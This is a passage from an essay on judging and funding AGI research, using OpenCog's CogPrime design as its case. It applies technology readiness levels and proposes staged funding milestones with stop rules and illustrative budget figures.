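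MOSES might reach a high readiness level by itself because companies have used it. CogPrime would score much lower, since Lavin and Renard (2020), in *Technology Readiness Levels for AI & ML*, give a system the level of its least ready part. Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026), in *RAIL*, add that a broad claim needs its own evidence. OpenCog's virtual dogs might reach level 4 or 5 as virtual pets, but they would get a lower level if presented as a step towards a human-level mind. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues likewise found that narrow technologies reached higher levels than general ones.

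The scale has serious limitations for this purpose. The least ready part sets only an upper limit on the readiness of the whole system, because ten mature components may still fail to work together. A level also shows how far a technology has come, not how likely it is to go further. Vasquez and colleagues cite interviews in which defence experts called the original scale ineffective for AI. Readiness levels are still useful for agreeing on what a milestone means. For example, a team that promises "integration" should have to show at least that the components work together in a laboratory.

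### Deciding in advance when to stop

Lavin and Renard end each level with a review. The reviewers either pass the technology to the next level or list the remaining tasks, and the team sometimes returns to an earlier level. A funder also needs a rule for ending payments, agreed with the team before work starts. Otherwise the team can blame any poor result on missing components.

A plan for CogPrime might look like this, again with invented figures.

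| Budget | Milestone | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | On problems where PLN stalls, exchanging unfinished work with MOSES raises the share solved by at least 15 percentage points, with equal computing time | The gain is below 5 points |
| $1 million | With help, the search grows by no more than half for each extra inference, up to ten inferences | It grows as fast as it does without help |
| $5 million | A crude version has every component, and its scores at four sizes predict the score at a fifth within a stated error | The prediction fails, and so does one repeat |
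| $14 million | The complete system learns to build new things from unfamiliar materials for people it has not met | Each variation requires new programming |

Someone outside the team should choose the problems for the first stage. With 400 problems for each version, the margin of error on the gain would be about seven points. The plan could allow one repeat, on new problems, if the gain fell between 5 and 15 points. The team should first check its translation code on simple cases.

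Fixed rules will sometimes end good projects. If a workable design had a 70% chance of passing each of the first three stages, it would have only a 34% chance of passing them all. A funder who lowers the thresholds will save more good designs but also pay for more bad ones. If tricky synergy is plausible, the funder should be lenient about the overall performance of an incomplete system and stricter about measurements for which the theory makes a clear prediction.

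### The $100,000 question

When Kruel asked in 2011 who should receive $100,000, Goertzel chose OpenCog. A year later he wrote that a design like CogPrime would take at least dozens of expert person-years to refine, implement and test. If it took 36 person-years at $100,000 each, the donation would have paid for less than 3% of the work. An unrestricted gift would have brought the system slightly closer to completion, but the donor would have learned almost nothing about whether it was worth completing.

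Goertzel also wrote that the system is hard to test meaningfully until the team has built and integrated nearly all of it, and that testing PLN or MOSES alone reveals little about the design as a thinking machine. If tricky synergy holds, he is right that a half-built system's overall score would have been uninformative. Completing his block-building task through the system's general mechanisms would be a very informative milestone, but by then the team would have spent most of the money.

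The first experiment in the plan would have provided useful evidence much earlier, even if tricky synergy holds, because it tests whether PLN and MOSES help each other rather than whether they beat a specialised program. A large gain would have supported the mechanism the design depends on most, and a well-run null result would have counted against it.

The result would have shown less about the whole design than an integrated test, so it would mainly have helped in deciding whether to pay for the second stage. A donor in 2011 could reasonably have refused to give $100,000 for general development but offered it for this experiment, on condition that the team agreed to the pass mark beforehand and published the result either way. The donor would still have had to compare the experiment with other uses of the money and decide whether a working AGI would be a good thing.
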